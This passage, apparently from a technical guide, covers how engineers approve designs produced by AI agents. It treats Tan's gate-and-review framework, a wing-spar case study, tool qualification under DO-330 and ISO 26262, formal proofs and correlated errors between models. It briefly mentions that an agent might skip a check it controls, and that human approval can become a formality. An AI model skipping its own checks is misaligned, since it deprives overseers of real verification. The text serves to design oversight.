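Legislators deleted all four conditions in May and left the details to the state's utilities commission. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the bill's sponsor then had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May. The conditions have no legal force, but they address a case that the definitions of responsible charge mostly leave out, in which an engineer knows a design thoroughly but is unable to refuse it.

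California's licensing board had no binding AI rule for engineers in progress either. Its July 2026 packet lists six pending rule changes, none about AI, and the only one on responsible charge concerns geologists and geophysicists. The packet also includes a motion for NCEES's August meeting that would define a seal as representing that the engineer is in "responsible control of the sealed document". The motion's stated purpose is to clarify the definition, and it does not mention AI. For now, California engineers approving an AI agent's design must meet the same test as for any other design.

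### Choosing the approver

A company can turn these rules and cases into five questions to ask before it appoints someone.

1. **Does this person know the subject?** A licence in some branch of engineering is not enough, as Case 98-3 shows. The approver should be able to judge the design without the tool. Large projects need several such people, and NSPE's code allows one engineer to seal a whole project if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment seal their own. If a tool prepared a segment, the company still needs a qualified engineer who directed that work.
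2. **Does this person know the tool?** The approver should know what it assumes when an input is missing and which errors it tends to make. Engineer A knew the subject but not the tool.
3. **Was this person involved before the tool ran?** The approver should have set or accepted the requirements, loads and limits. In California an engineer may be able to make up for a late start by studying the design, but NSPE would require more than a review.
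4. **Is there enough time, and access to the data?** The chief engineer in Case 86-2 had too many projects to review each design in detail.
5. **Can this person refuse?** The approver needs the authority to hold the design back, and a refusal should not damage the approver's pay or career.

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to design a steel footbridge and has 120 drawings to release. One candidate to approve them is a licensed structural engineer who has designed several similar bridges. She set the loads and the limits on the bridge's movement before the agent started. She also tried the agent on two bridges the firm had already built and learned that it sometimes puts a support in the wrong place. She has two weeks for the review, or about 40 minutes per drawing, and other engineers will check the detailed calculations. She can stop the release without asking the project manager. She is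 an acceptable choice and should be able to answer California's questions.

The other candidate is the firm's chief engineer, who has thirty years of experience with bridges and is better known. He has never used the agent and took no part in the design. The drawings reach him on Thursday morning for release that evening, so he has four minutes for each, and his bonus depends on meeting the date. He knows the subject better than anyone else in the firm, but he fails on the other four questions, so the firm should not appoint him.

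If he had two weeks, the data and a bonus that did not depend on the date, he might learn enough about the bridge and the agent to meet California's requirements. To meet NSPE's, he would also have to go back to the loads and limits and direct any changes, so the firm would be paying him to repeat the other engineer's work.

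## Deciding which design steps need a human decision

It would be simple for the engineer reviewing the footbridge to give every drawing equal time, or to wait and review the finished package once, but either would be a poor use of her time. If she gave each of the 120 drawings 40 minutes, the handrail fixings would get as much attention as the supports, where she knows the agent makes mistakes.

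### Why uniform review works badly

If an engineer reviews a design only at the end, early errors have already affected later steps. With the pump bracket, the agent applied the load in the wrong direction, and the optimiser then thinned the arm to suit that load. Before the optimiser ran, an engineer could have caught the error by comparing the load arrow in the model with one sentence of the requirement. The error is harder to catch at the end, because the shape, mass, stress plot and report are all based on the same wrong load and agree with each other.

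Reviewers also pay less attention to each part of a large package. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 sets of software changes, each covering several files. Each additional file in a set cut the odds that a given file received any review comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files cut the odds by about 60%. The paper also cites an experiment with 106 participants, in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. Sets of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bugs. Very small sets did worse, perhaps because the reviewer had too little context, so splitting the work as finely as possible is not the best approach. These differences were modest, and nobody has run the same study on engineering drawings.

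Reviewing every item separately may also make reviewers less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The agents may have improved over those months, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

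Busy reviewers examine some changes more closely than others. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 36% of developers reported assessing the risk of a change to decide how closely to look at it. One developer judged a change's importance partly by who wrote it, since a certain colleague worked on critical parts. Reviewers lose that clue when the same agent writes everything. Instead of leaving these choices to each reviewer, a company can decide in advance which steps need a person.

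### Six ways to accept a result

Tan's framework, published in October 2026, is a method for deciding in advance which design steps need a human decision. It divides the work into steps small enough that each needs only one method of acceptance. For example, checking an engineering report is split into separate steps because a program can compare the numbers with the calculations, but an engineer has to judge whether the report is complete and clear.

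Each step then gets one of six arrangements. (Tan uses five letters, with two versions of C.)

| Arrangement | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate (A) | AI produces the result, and a fixed program admits it only if it meets an approved rule | Every admitted result meets the rule as written, if the checking program is sound |
| Statistical gate (B) | AI produces the result, and a score decides whether to admit it, with the pass mark set from a sample of correctly judged cases | With a stated confidence, errors among admitted results stay below a stated rate, and the gate admits at least a stated share |
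| Human judgement with AI advice (C, assist) | A person produces the result or decision, and any AI material stays labelled as advice | An authorised person made the decision |
| Human acceptance of an AI draft (C, adjudicate) | AI writes a draft, and a person accepts, revises or rejects it | No draft goes out without an authorised person's recorded acceptance |
| Established tool kept (D) | Existing software does the step as before | The established tool produced the result, within the range of problems it suits |
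| No AI (E) | Usually, people do the step | Nothing made by AI contributed to the result |

A deterministic gate does not depend on the AI being reliable. If the AI produces poor designs, the gate rejects more of them. A sound gate may also reject good designs, which wastes time but does not let a bad one through.

A statistical gate only makes sense for recurring work, such as summarising thousands of standard inspection records, because guaranteeing even a modest error limit takes hundreds of correctly judged examples. A company designing one bridge has no such set of repeated tasks to sample. The guarantee also covers just one kind of task and one version of the AI, and it does not establish that any particular summary is right.

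The two human arrangements ensure that a person with authority makes the decision, but they do not ensure that the decision is correct. The record shows who decided, on what evidence and for what reasons, and which parts came from AI. It does not show how often that person is right, and AI advice can make a decision worse through automation bias. Adding a person to a step therefore does not necessarily improve it.

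The six arrangements also do not form a ranking. Many tasks need both a gate and an engineer. A gate can check a narrow detail with certainty, such as where the holes are, while an engineer judges a broader question, such as whether the shape makes sense, with less certainty.

When the work is divided into steps, part of a requirement may not be covered by any of them. If a reviewer looks only at what the gates leave out, nobody checks anything that is missing from both the gates and the reviewer's instructions. In much the same way, neither of two firms checked the Hyatt connection. Tan therefore requires evidence that the steps together cover the whole task, and accepts that this usually depends on an engineer's judgement.

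### The wing-spar study

A spar is a beam that runs along the inside of a wing. Tan tried the framework on the analysis of an aluminium spar segment 2.4 metres long, clamped at one end (the root) and loaded at the other (the tip). The analysis had 17 steps:

- **One deterministic gate**, for a program written by AI to draw the spar.
- **Six established tools**, which made the mesh, prepared the solver's input, solved the equations, extracted the results, compared them with the criteria and assembled the numbers for the report.
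- **Four human acceptances of AI drafts**, covering the specified dimensions, the suitability of the drawn shape, the acceptance criteria and the report's text.
- **Six human judgements with AI advice**, including the choice of loads, the adequacy of the mesh and the response to any unresolved result.

Comparing a stress with its limit is a step for an established tool rather than an AI. A program could easily check an AI's answer, but it would do so by making the same comparison, so the AI would add nothing.

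Before the run, Tan fixed the arrangement for every step, the acceptance criteria and the versions of the tools. Digital fingerprints of 61 items, including the criteria and the tools, would have revealed any later change to them.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the drawing program without access to the gate's code or an engineer's reference version. The gate ran the program, reloaded the resulting shape and made 23 checks of its faces, holes, stiffeners and areas. Positions could be off by at most 0.001 mm. Tan had already tested the gate on 15 deliberately wrong shapes, including one with a hole moved by 1 mm, and it had rejected them all.

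The AI had three attempts to write a program that passed the gate. If all three had failed, an engineer's program would have gone through the same gate, and the work would have stopped if that failed too. The AI's first program passed all 23 checks. One success is weak evidence about how often the model gets a spar right, but the gate would have caught a wrong position or a missing hole. Tan personally made the separate judgment of whether the shape suited the analysis.

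### Why 246.5 MPa did not pass against a limit of 469

The stress criterion required the stress in the flange (the wide, flat part of the spar) to be no more than 469 MPa, the allowable value for yielding, or permanent deformation. It also required the calculated stress to have settled, changing by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes.

Tan expected trouble at the clamped corner, where the calculated stress kept rising as the mesh got finer. The rule therefore left out the 0.20 metres of flange nearest the root. In the run, the highest remaining stress appeared at the opposite end, at the corner where the load enters the spar. Under the largest load, it rose from 182.6 MPa on the medium mesh to 246.5 MPa on the fine one:

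(246.5 − 182.6) / 246.5 = 25.9%

The result was only 53% of the limit, but it was still rising as the mesh got finer, so it was not yet a reliable estimate of the stress. If each finer mesh raised it by the same proportion, the third would take it above 600 MPa. It might also level off, or be a peak that comes from how the model applies the load and would not occur in a real spar. The calculation could not show which of these was true, so the program comparing the results with the criteria recorded "not converged" and the question went to an engineer.

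The same program passed the spar for buckling, a sudden sideways collapse under load. The buckling factor is the multiple of the load at which the modelled spar would buckle.

| | Highest flange stress | Buckling factor |
|---|---|---|
| Medium mesh | 182.6 MPa | 4.840 |
| Fine mesh | 246.5 MPa | 4.835 |
| Change | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| Change allowed | 5% | 1% |
| Limit | At most 469 MPa | At least 1.5 |
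| Outcome | Referred to an engineer | Pass |

A third check compared the simple analysis with one that allows for large deflections. The two agreed within the 5% tolerance, but this result also went to an engineer. Tan had declared this requirement beforehand because nobody had shown that the model's way of applying the load stayed accurate as the tip rotated.

After recording the verdicts, Tan checked the flange again, leaving out 0.20 metres at each end. The highest stress was then 179.4 MPa on the medium mesh and 179.7 MPa on the fine one, a change of about 0.2%. If the rule had left out the tip as well as the root, the flange would have passed.

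Tan did not change the rule. Leaving out the tip may be reasonable, but an engineer who chooses the excluded zone after seeing the stresses can make almost any part pass. Under the framework, a better rule becomes a new version, which the engineer sets before the next run. The revised zone would not have settled everything, because stress in the stiffeners, which had changed by 16.4%, still changed by about 13% when Tan left out the areas next to the flanges.

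The study is a demonstration by a single author, Tan, who wrote the framework, approved the criteria, judged the unresolved results and ran the full analysis once. The criteria were the project's own, not an aviation regulator's, and Tan did not compare the scheme with engineers doing the same work in the usual way. The study is good evidence that a team can operate such a scheme, but not that the scheme makes spars safer or saves time. Tan also did not test a statistical gate.

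### The gap between a requirement and its rule

The problem at the spar's tip came from the stress rule, which Tan had approved. The program applied the rule correctly, but the rule did not account for a peak at the tip. Before a program can check a requirement such as "the spar must withstand its loads", somebody has to turn it into numbers, zones and tolerances.

An error can enter in two places. The checking program may implement the rule incorrectly, which testing can reveal and mathematical proof can sometimes exclude. The rule may also fail to express the requirement. When the requirement is in ordinary language, neither a proof nor an engineer's approval of the rule can exclude this second error.

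For the spar, the gap was easy to see because it held up a pass. A gap that lets an unsafe design pass is more dangerous. If the rule for the pump bracket were "stress below 180 MPa" with no mention of the direction of the force, the gate would work as intended and still pass the thinned arm, which would then fold in service.

Tan gives a formula for when a gate improves on the process it replaces. Let *a* be the share of cases the gate admits, and *m* the old process's error rate on those same cases. Let *e* be the share of admitted results that break the rule, and *g* the share that meet the rule but not the requirement. The share of correct results then rises by at least

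*a* × (*m* − *e* − *g*)

This assumes that the fallback handles rejected cases as well as the old process would have. Suppose a gate admits 80% of cases, engineers used to get 5% of those wrong, and the checking program is sound, so *e* is zero. If the rule misses the requirement in 2% of admitted cases, the overall error rate falls by 0.8 × (5 − 2) = 2.4 percentage points. If it misses the requirement in 7%, the error rate rises by 1.6 points, even though the checking program makes no mistakes. The old error rate should also be measured on the *admitted* cases, because they may be easier than the rest.

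These rates are meaningful only for recurring work, and even then *g* is hard to measure. The formula is still a useful reminder that writing the rule is itself a design step that needs a human decision. In the spar study, AI helped draft the criteria, and Tan approved them before any results existed.

### Severity and reversibility

Tan's procedure sorts steps mainly by which checks are available. The severity of a possible failure matters only indirectly, through an organisation's decision about what AI may produce, so a misplaced hole in a wing could get the same gate as one in a coat rack.

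Aviation regulators already take severity into account. The CAA's *Level of involvement (LoI) in a certification project* explains how the UK regulator chooses which parts of an aircraft project to examine itself. The applicant divides the evidence into items. For each one, the regulator estimates how likely the design is to break a requirement without anyone noticing, based on the item's novelty, its complexity and the applicant's record. It then considers whether such an error would be critical, for example because it could contribute to a hazardous failure.

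| Likelihood of an unnoticed error | If the error would not be critical | If it would be critical |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| Low | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| Medium | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| High | Class 3 | Class 4 |

The regulator does not verify class 1 items. It reviews a small part of the evidence for class 2 and a large part for class 3. For class 4 it also examines the interpretation of test results in detail and takes part in many of the tests. The company still has to do its own checks in every class.

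A change of software tools can make an item novel. Suppose the pump bracket is critical but simple, and the company has an excellent record. Switching from the company's usual tools to an unfamiliar AI agent moves the bracket from class 1 to class 2. If the company's record were unknown, the same switch would move it from class 3 to class 4. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2024), also counts an item as complex when it is hard to establish how a finite element model should represent its supports and other boundary conditions. The tip of Tan's spar could well count as complex for this reason.

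Whether a design step needs a human decision also depends on how easily it can be reversed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list reversibility among the properties that determine how much control a delegated task needs, along with the severity of failure, the difficulty of checking the result and the extent to which success is a matter of preference. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) rules out AI agents altogether where actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or where nobody can verify the outcome.

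Taken literally, the high-stakes condition would keep agents out of all safety-critical design, which seems too strict. A bad drawing of a wing does no harm while someone can still delete the file. A thickness is easy to change while it exists only in the drawing, expensive to change once the supplier has cut the tooling, and nearly impossible to change once 300 aircraft are flying with it. The human decision should come before the design becomes difficult to change, and there may be several such points before the final signature.

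### A procedure for sorting the steps

The first five instructions below roughly follow Tan's order, and the rest add severity, reversibility and the reviewers' time.

1. Write down what the step must achieve. If different parts of it need different kinds of check, split it.
2. If an established tool already does the step and AI would add nothing worth having, keep the tool.
3. If AI cannot help, or the law, the client or the company forbids it, leave the step to people.
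4. If AI can help but a person has to make the decision, let the AI advise and keep its advice labelled.
5. Otherwise, let the AI produce the result. Use a deterministic gate if an approved rule and a tested checking program exist today, or a statistical gate if the work recurs and someone has calibrated one. If neither exists, a named engineer accepts or rejects each draft.
6. Ask what would happen if a wrong result got through. If it could injure someone, and later steps would build on it or make it hard to undo, add a human decision before the next step starts, even if there is a gate. If the harm would be slight and a later check would catch it, the gate is enough.
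7. Add up the hours that the human decisions need. If the reviewers do not have them, slow the agent down, find more reviewers or build a better gate.
8. Before the tool runs, record the criteria, the fallback and the person who decides if the evidence is inconclusive.

For the pump bracket, the result might look like this:

| Design step | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the force, its direction and the stress limit | Engineer decides, with AI advice | Every later step inherits an error here |
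| Draw the arm | Deterministic gate | A program can measure the shape |
| Apply the force in the model | Deterministic gate, then an engineer confirms | An error could injure someone, and the optimiser would build on it |
| Calculate the stress | Established tool | AI would add nothing |
| Decide what to do if the stress has not settled | Engineer decides, with AI advice | The rule may not cover the case |
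| Write the report | Program checks the numbers; engineer accepts the AI's text | Clarity needs a reader |
| Release the drawing | Approver decides | Someone must answer for the design |

The engineer needs a few minutes and a picture of the model to confirm the force. This check would have prevented the bracket's failure.

The framework in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are novel, irreversible or high-impact. The paper also recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the work, pausing low-priority agents or adding people.

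A reviewer who approves a design step also needs enough control over the system, and enough insight into it, to answer for the result. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) present a method for finding steps where a reviewer has authority but lacks enough control or insight. Their example is a paralegal who approves contract changes suggested by an AI without being able to trace the reasons. They tested the method mostly on students, so its value in industry is uncertain, but any step that requires human approval is still worth checking for this problem.

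### Signs of a wrong classification

Some mistakes in sorting the steps only show up in use.

- **The gate turns out to be a person.** Before the controlled run, Tan audited the records of an earlier analysis of the same spar. Checks that those records had presented as formal or statistical were, on the surviving evidence, human judgements that nobody had written down. Of the 22 items in the audit, 20 depended on human judgement and none had all the evidence the framework required.
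- **People keep adjusting the criteria after seeing the results.** The rule probably does not express the requirement, and the step needs an engineer's judgement until someone writes a better one.
- **Later tests reject designs that the gate admitted.** The rule may be missing part of the requirement, so a stricter tolerance may not help.
- **The gate sends almost everything to an engineer.** The step is a human decision in practice, and the schedule should allow time for it.
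- **The reviewer approves everything quickly and changes nothing.** *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses the time taken to approve, the share of proposals edited and the share rejected as evidence of whether human approval is real. If it is a formality, the agent is working with more freedom than the company's policy allows. A low rejection rate can also mean that the drafts are good, so someone has to examine a sample before deciding.
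- **Competent engineers disagree about whether a result is acceptable.** A program can apply one side's view consistently, but it cannot settle the disagreement.

A correct classification can also become outdated. When the AI is updated, a statistical gate's guarantee no longer holds until someone recalibrates the gate. A change to an approved rule means re-examining every gate that uses it. EASA likewise reconsiders how closely to examine an item when a problem or change during the project undermines its earlier assumptions.

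## Qualifying the tool or checking each output

In Tan's wing-spar study, a gate measured the shape the AI drew, so nobody had to trust the AI. The solver that calculated the stresses had no such gate, and Tan relied on it as an established tool. With any design tool, engineers can either check everything it produces or show in advance that it is dependable enough for a stated use and then drop some of the checks. Tool qualification is the formal way of showing this.

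Qualifying a tool takes much more work than checking one of its outputs, but a team does it only once. If qualifying a code generator took 3,000 hours and checking one block of its code took two, qualification would save time only after 1,500 blocks. A team that needs only a few dozen blocks would do better to check each one.

### Aircraft software

DO-330 is the main document on qualifying tools for aircraft software. The US standards body RTCA issued it in 2011 alongside DO-178C, its guidance on the software itself. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts both as one way, though not the only way, to comply with its rules. The equivalent from the European regulator, EASA, is *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

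Rapita Systems, which sells test tools, explains that a tool needs qualification when a team uses it to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying its output. According to Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013), the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage automation, provided that a tool was at least as dependable as the manual work it replaced.

The amount of evidence depends partly on what a faulty tool could do. DO-178C has three criteria, which LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing v2.0* sets out:

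- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some *other* check or development step.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the team relies on it only for the check it performs.

The tool qualification level (TQL) also depends on the software level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. TQL-1 is the strictest.

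| How the team uses the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 (writes software) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 (checks, and replaces another step) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 (only checks) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Tools that write software face stricter rules than tools that check it because a faulty generator can introduce errors, while a faulty checker can only miss existing ones.

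DO-178C puts several checks in a row so that one can catch what another misses. Criterion 2 applies when a team relies on a tool for one check and drops another. Suppose a tool proves that no calculation in a program can overflow (produce a number too large to store). Criterion 3 applies if the team uses the tool only to confirm this, but criterion 2 applies if the team also drops its overflow tests. Pothon notes that a team that cannot get the records needed for TQL-4 can instead qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep the other check.

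At TQL-5, the team mainly has to write down what it needs the tool to do and show that the tool does it in the environment where it will be used. From TQL-4 upwards, the tool's requirements must describe *all* its functions, including those the team will never use, and somebody must verify the tool against them. At TQL-1, the developer works about as rigorously as for level A software. The tests must even cover outside components the tool calls, such as file-reading routines. Qualification applies only to a stated use, so the team has to make the case again for each new project.

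### Cars

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assigns each tool a tool confidence level (TCL) based on two ratings. *Tool impact* is whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product or leave one undetected. *Tool error detection* is how likely the team is to prevent or notice that error, for example through later tests.

| | High confidence of catching the error | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
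|---|---|---|---|
| Tool cannot cause or miss an error | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Tool could cause or miss an error | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, the team can point to a record of successful use, assess how the vendor developed the tool, test the tool itself, or choose one developed to a safety standard. ISO 26262 recommends the last two methods most strongly for the most dangerous functions.

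The scales are easy to confuse because they run in opposite directions. Level A is the most demanding for aircraft software, but D is the most demanding safety integrity level for cars. TQL-1 is the strictest qualification level, whereas TCL1 requires no qualification.

The examples are a code generator and a test checker, which compares test results with the expected ones and records a pass or fail. The aircraft column assumes level A software.

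| Tool and use | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Code generator; nobody verifies the code | Criterion 1, TQL-1 | TCL3 |
| Code generator; the team fully verifies the code | No qualification | TCL1 |
| Test checker; replaces comparison by hand | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TCL3, or lower if later tests would probably reveal a missed failure |
| Test checker; the team also drops another check | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | Probably TCL3, since the dropped check might have caught the error |

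The car standard gives partial credit for later checks that would probably catch an error. In aviation, the team must either verify the tool's output or qualify the tool.

### Why language models fit badly

An AI agent that wrote level A flight software would need TQL-1 qualification if nobody verified its code. Its developer would have to describe everything the agent does and test the agent against that description. This is possible for a code generator, which translates a limited set of diagram blocks. But a large language model accepts any request in plain language, and its answers vary from run to run, so nobody can write a complete description of what it does.

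If a qualified tool or its environment changes, the FAA expects an analysis of what the change affects. The maker of a code generator can usually list what changed in a new version, but a new version of a language model could behave differently on any task, so the analysis has no obvious limits. If the provider allows it, a company can avoid this analysis by freezing the model, its instructions and its settings, but the frozen model still has no complete description.

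Agents that draft safety analyses are even harder to qualify, because there is no agreed correct answer to test them against. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. The hazard is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia. Five experienced engineers would also draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause harm), and it may take years for an incident to reveal a hazard that all five missed. Siddique therefore proposes qualifying the whole workflow, including how people use the tool, instead of the tool alone. This makes sense for hazard lists but is unnecessary for work such as positioning a hole, where a program can measure the result.

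Neither scheme forbids AI agents. A team can use an agent without qualifying it if they verify its output, and in a car project strong enough checks would put the agent at TCL1. Someone still has to make sure the checks happen. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant for cars, with a separate verification tool for the developer because an agent could skip a check it controls.

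Checking one property of the output gives little evidence about the others. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots, all now old, for code that complied fully with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. A checking program found between 13 and 67 violations in each answer, though these totals are only a rough guide, since 12 of ChatGPT's 18 came from one line of test data. DeepSeek's answer had the fewest violations but did not compile. Under DO-178C, a checking program like this one earns credit only for showing that code follows the coding standard, and the team has to show by other means that the code works.

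Standards bodies are working on rules for AI design tools. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes methods, including some for AI that helps to design safety functions, but sets no requirements. Those are planned for the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope of the series includes using AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions", and Siddique notes that an annex to Part 1 deals with qualifying AI tools.

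ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. According to the ISO/IEC project record, Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change, so an approver should not treat it as a settled standard.

### How many successful trials are enough?

A team can also leave aside how a tool works and count its failures. If the tool fails at a true rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that *k* trials in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*k*. When that chance is below 5%, an unbroken run of successes would be surprising, so the team can rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. The highest rate it cannot rule out is

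*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For long runs, the bound is close to 3/*k*, a rule of thumb that Tan also gives. If one trial fails, the team needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support a failure rate of 1%.

Somebody also has to judge every trial correctly. At two hours each, 299 trials would take an engineer about 15 weeks. A 1% failure rate is also high for parts that could kill someone. At that rate, a company that used the tool for 100 different parts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong.

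The trials must also resemble the work to come. Running an agent 299 times on the pump bracket would show little about how well it handles other parts. If engineers adjust the agent's instructions until it passes all 299 test cases, they have fitted it to those cases and need 299 new ones. They also need 299 new cases whenever the model changes.

Deliberately difficult tests, such as the faulty shapes that Tan tried on the spar gate, are a good way to find mistakes in a checking program. The formula does not apply to them because they are not a random sample of the errors an AI might make.

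### The wind-turbine foundation

The AI system of Yu and colleagues designed a floating foundation for a 20 MW turbine. The foundation needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang, a demonstration design that took more than 200 researchers and engineers two years. The estimated cost per kilowatt is also 8.1% lower.

The system stops searching when a design passes an "automated reviewer", a formula that scores five qualities out of 100 and takes their weighted average. Steel use counts for 30%, cost for 25%, and capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life for 15% each. To pass, a design needs at least 85 overall and at least 60 for each quality.

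Separate simulations check strength, stability and resonance, so the score is not the only safeguard. But the score measures economy more than safety. A design with 60 points for fatigue life and 90 for everything else would score 85.5 overall and pass.

Yu and colleagues argue that the score predicts what a certifier would approve. They scored 11 real projects with the formula, scored them again against published classification rules, and found a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 would mean that both methods put the projects in the same order. This is weaker evidence than it looks:

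- The same team produced both sets of scores.
- The team had already used these projects to calibrate the formula, so they were not a fresh test.
- With 11 projects the correlation is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 0.9.
- The projects were real ones, not rejected designs, so the comparison cannot show whether the formula would reject a bad design.

The pass mark of 85 is the 90th percentile of scores among the reference projects that had passed a regulatory review. About nine in ten of those projects scored lower, so a design can score below 85 and still be acceptable to a certifier.

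The team then submitted its highest-scoring design, with 91 points, to the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures. The society's experts raised three rounds of questions, first about the design's rationale and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. The team replied with further analyses and some changes to the design. The society then granted approval in principle, which means the concept meets the relevant rules and can proceed to detailed design.

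Yu and colleagues treat this approval as validating the pass mark, but one approval shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 95%. The design was also the best one available and passed after revision, so it is a poor guide to how an unrevised design with 86 points would do. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in ten designs above the mark would fail, the team would need 29 consecutive approvals of designs picked at random from that group. Submitting a few designs that scored 75 would also help. If the society approved those too, the pass mark would be stricter than necessary.

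The approval is much better evidence about the foundation itself, because the society's experts examined the design instead of relying on the tool, and they asked for more until they were satisfied.

### Machine-checked proof

For some software, a team can prove that a property holds in every case instead of testing a sample of cases. Someone states the property precisely, such as "no input makes this program crash". A person or an AI writes the proof, and a program called a proof checker tests each logical step. The AI does not need qualification, because the checker rejects a faulty proof. The team still has to trust the checker, but it rarely changes and has one well-defined job.

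Experts used to need years to write such proofs for a real program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but a proof checker makes reading it unnecessary.

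People do have to read what the proofs establish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, which are places where a test program feeds data into a library. The proofs establish that the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for inputs under 64 MB and on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not establish that a library gives the right answer, and a program that never crashes could still calculate the wrong drug dose.

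Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to choosing the property, the model and the assumptions. Similarly, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to turn thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments into machine-checked proofs. People had to audit the definitions and theorem statements by hand, which was the main bottleneck.

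Suppose a plant's control program must never open valve B while valve A is open. An agent proves that the program never sends the command to open B until it has sent the command to close A. The proof is correct, but it covers only the commands, and valve A could jam open. An engineer has to notice this gap and either add a position sensor to valve A or accept the assumption that it always closes.

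Before relying on a proof, an approver should be able to answer these questions:

1. **Property:** Does the proved statement express the requirement, or only part of it?
2. **Inputs:** Could the product receive an input outside the range that the proof covers?
3. **Machine:** Does the modelled processor and operating system match the one in the product?
4. **Unproved parts:** Which sensors, libraries and other components does the proof take for granted?
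5. **Version:** Does the proof apply to the exact program that will go into the product?

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises a case in which a formally verified cryptographic library produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an unproved lower layer of code that it depended on. A week later, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote on behalf of the library's developer, Cryspen, that the company was revising its documentation to describe the library's guarantees more precisely. He recommended explaining what each proof covers, what it assumes and where its limits are. An approver needs this information before the release.

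### When several AI models agree

Where no proof or measuring program is available, a team may be tempted to ask a second AI model whether the first one is right. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bracket's stress is below its limit, and suppose that each model answers wrongly 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. In general, for two models with the same error rate,

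P(both wrong) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 2.6% of cases, about ten times as often as the independent calculation suggests. Since both give the same wrong answer, nothing alerts the team.

Models' errors do appear to be substantially correlated. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Tan also cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who observed that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but be less likely to catch each other's.

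One likely reason is that the models learn from much the same text. They may also receive the same flawed request. If the requirement for the bracket omitted the direction of the force, every model would have to guess, and they might all guess downward. Checking with a different company's model would not supply the missing direction.

A second model can still help, as it did in the finite element tests by Hamdi and colleagues. Disagreement is especially useful because, on a yes-or-no question, it means one model is wrong, and an engineer can find out which.

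Tan recommends measuring how well agreement between the models predicts a correct answer before relying on it. This requires cases with known answers, and the earlier formula gives the number needed. To support a claim that the models are wrong less than 1% of the time when they agree, the team would need 299 cases in which the models agreed, and the agreed answer would have to be right in all of them.

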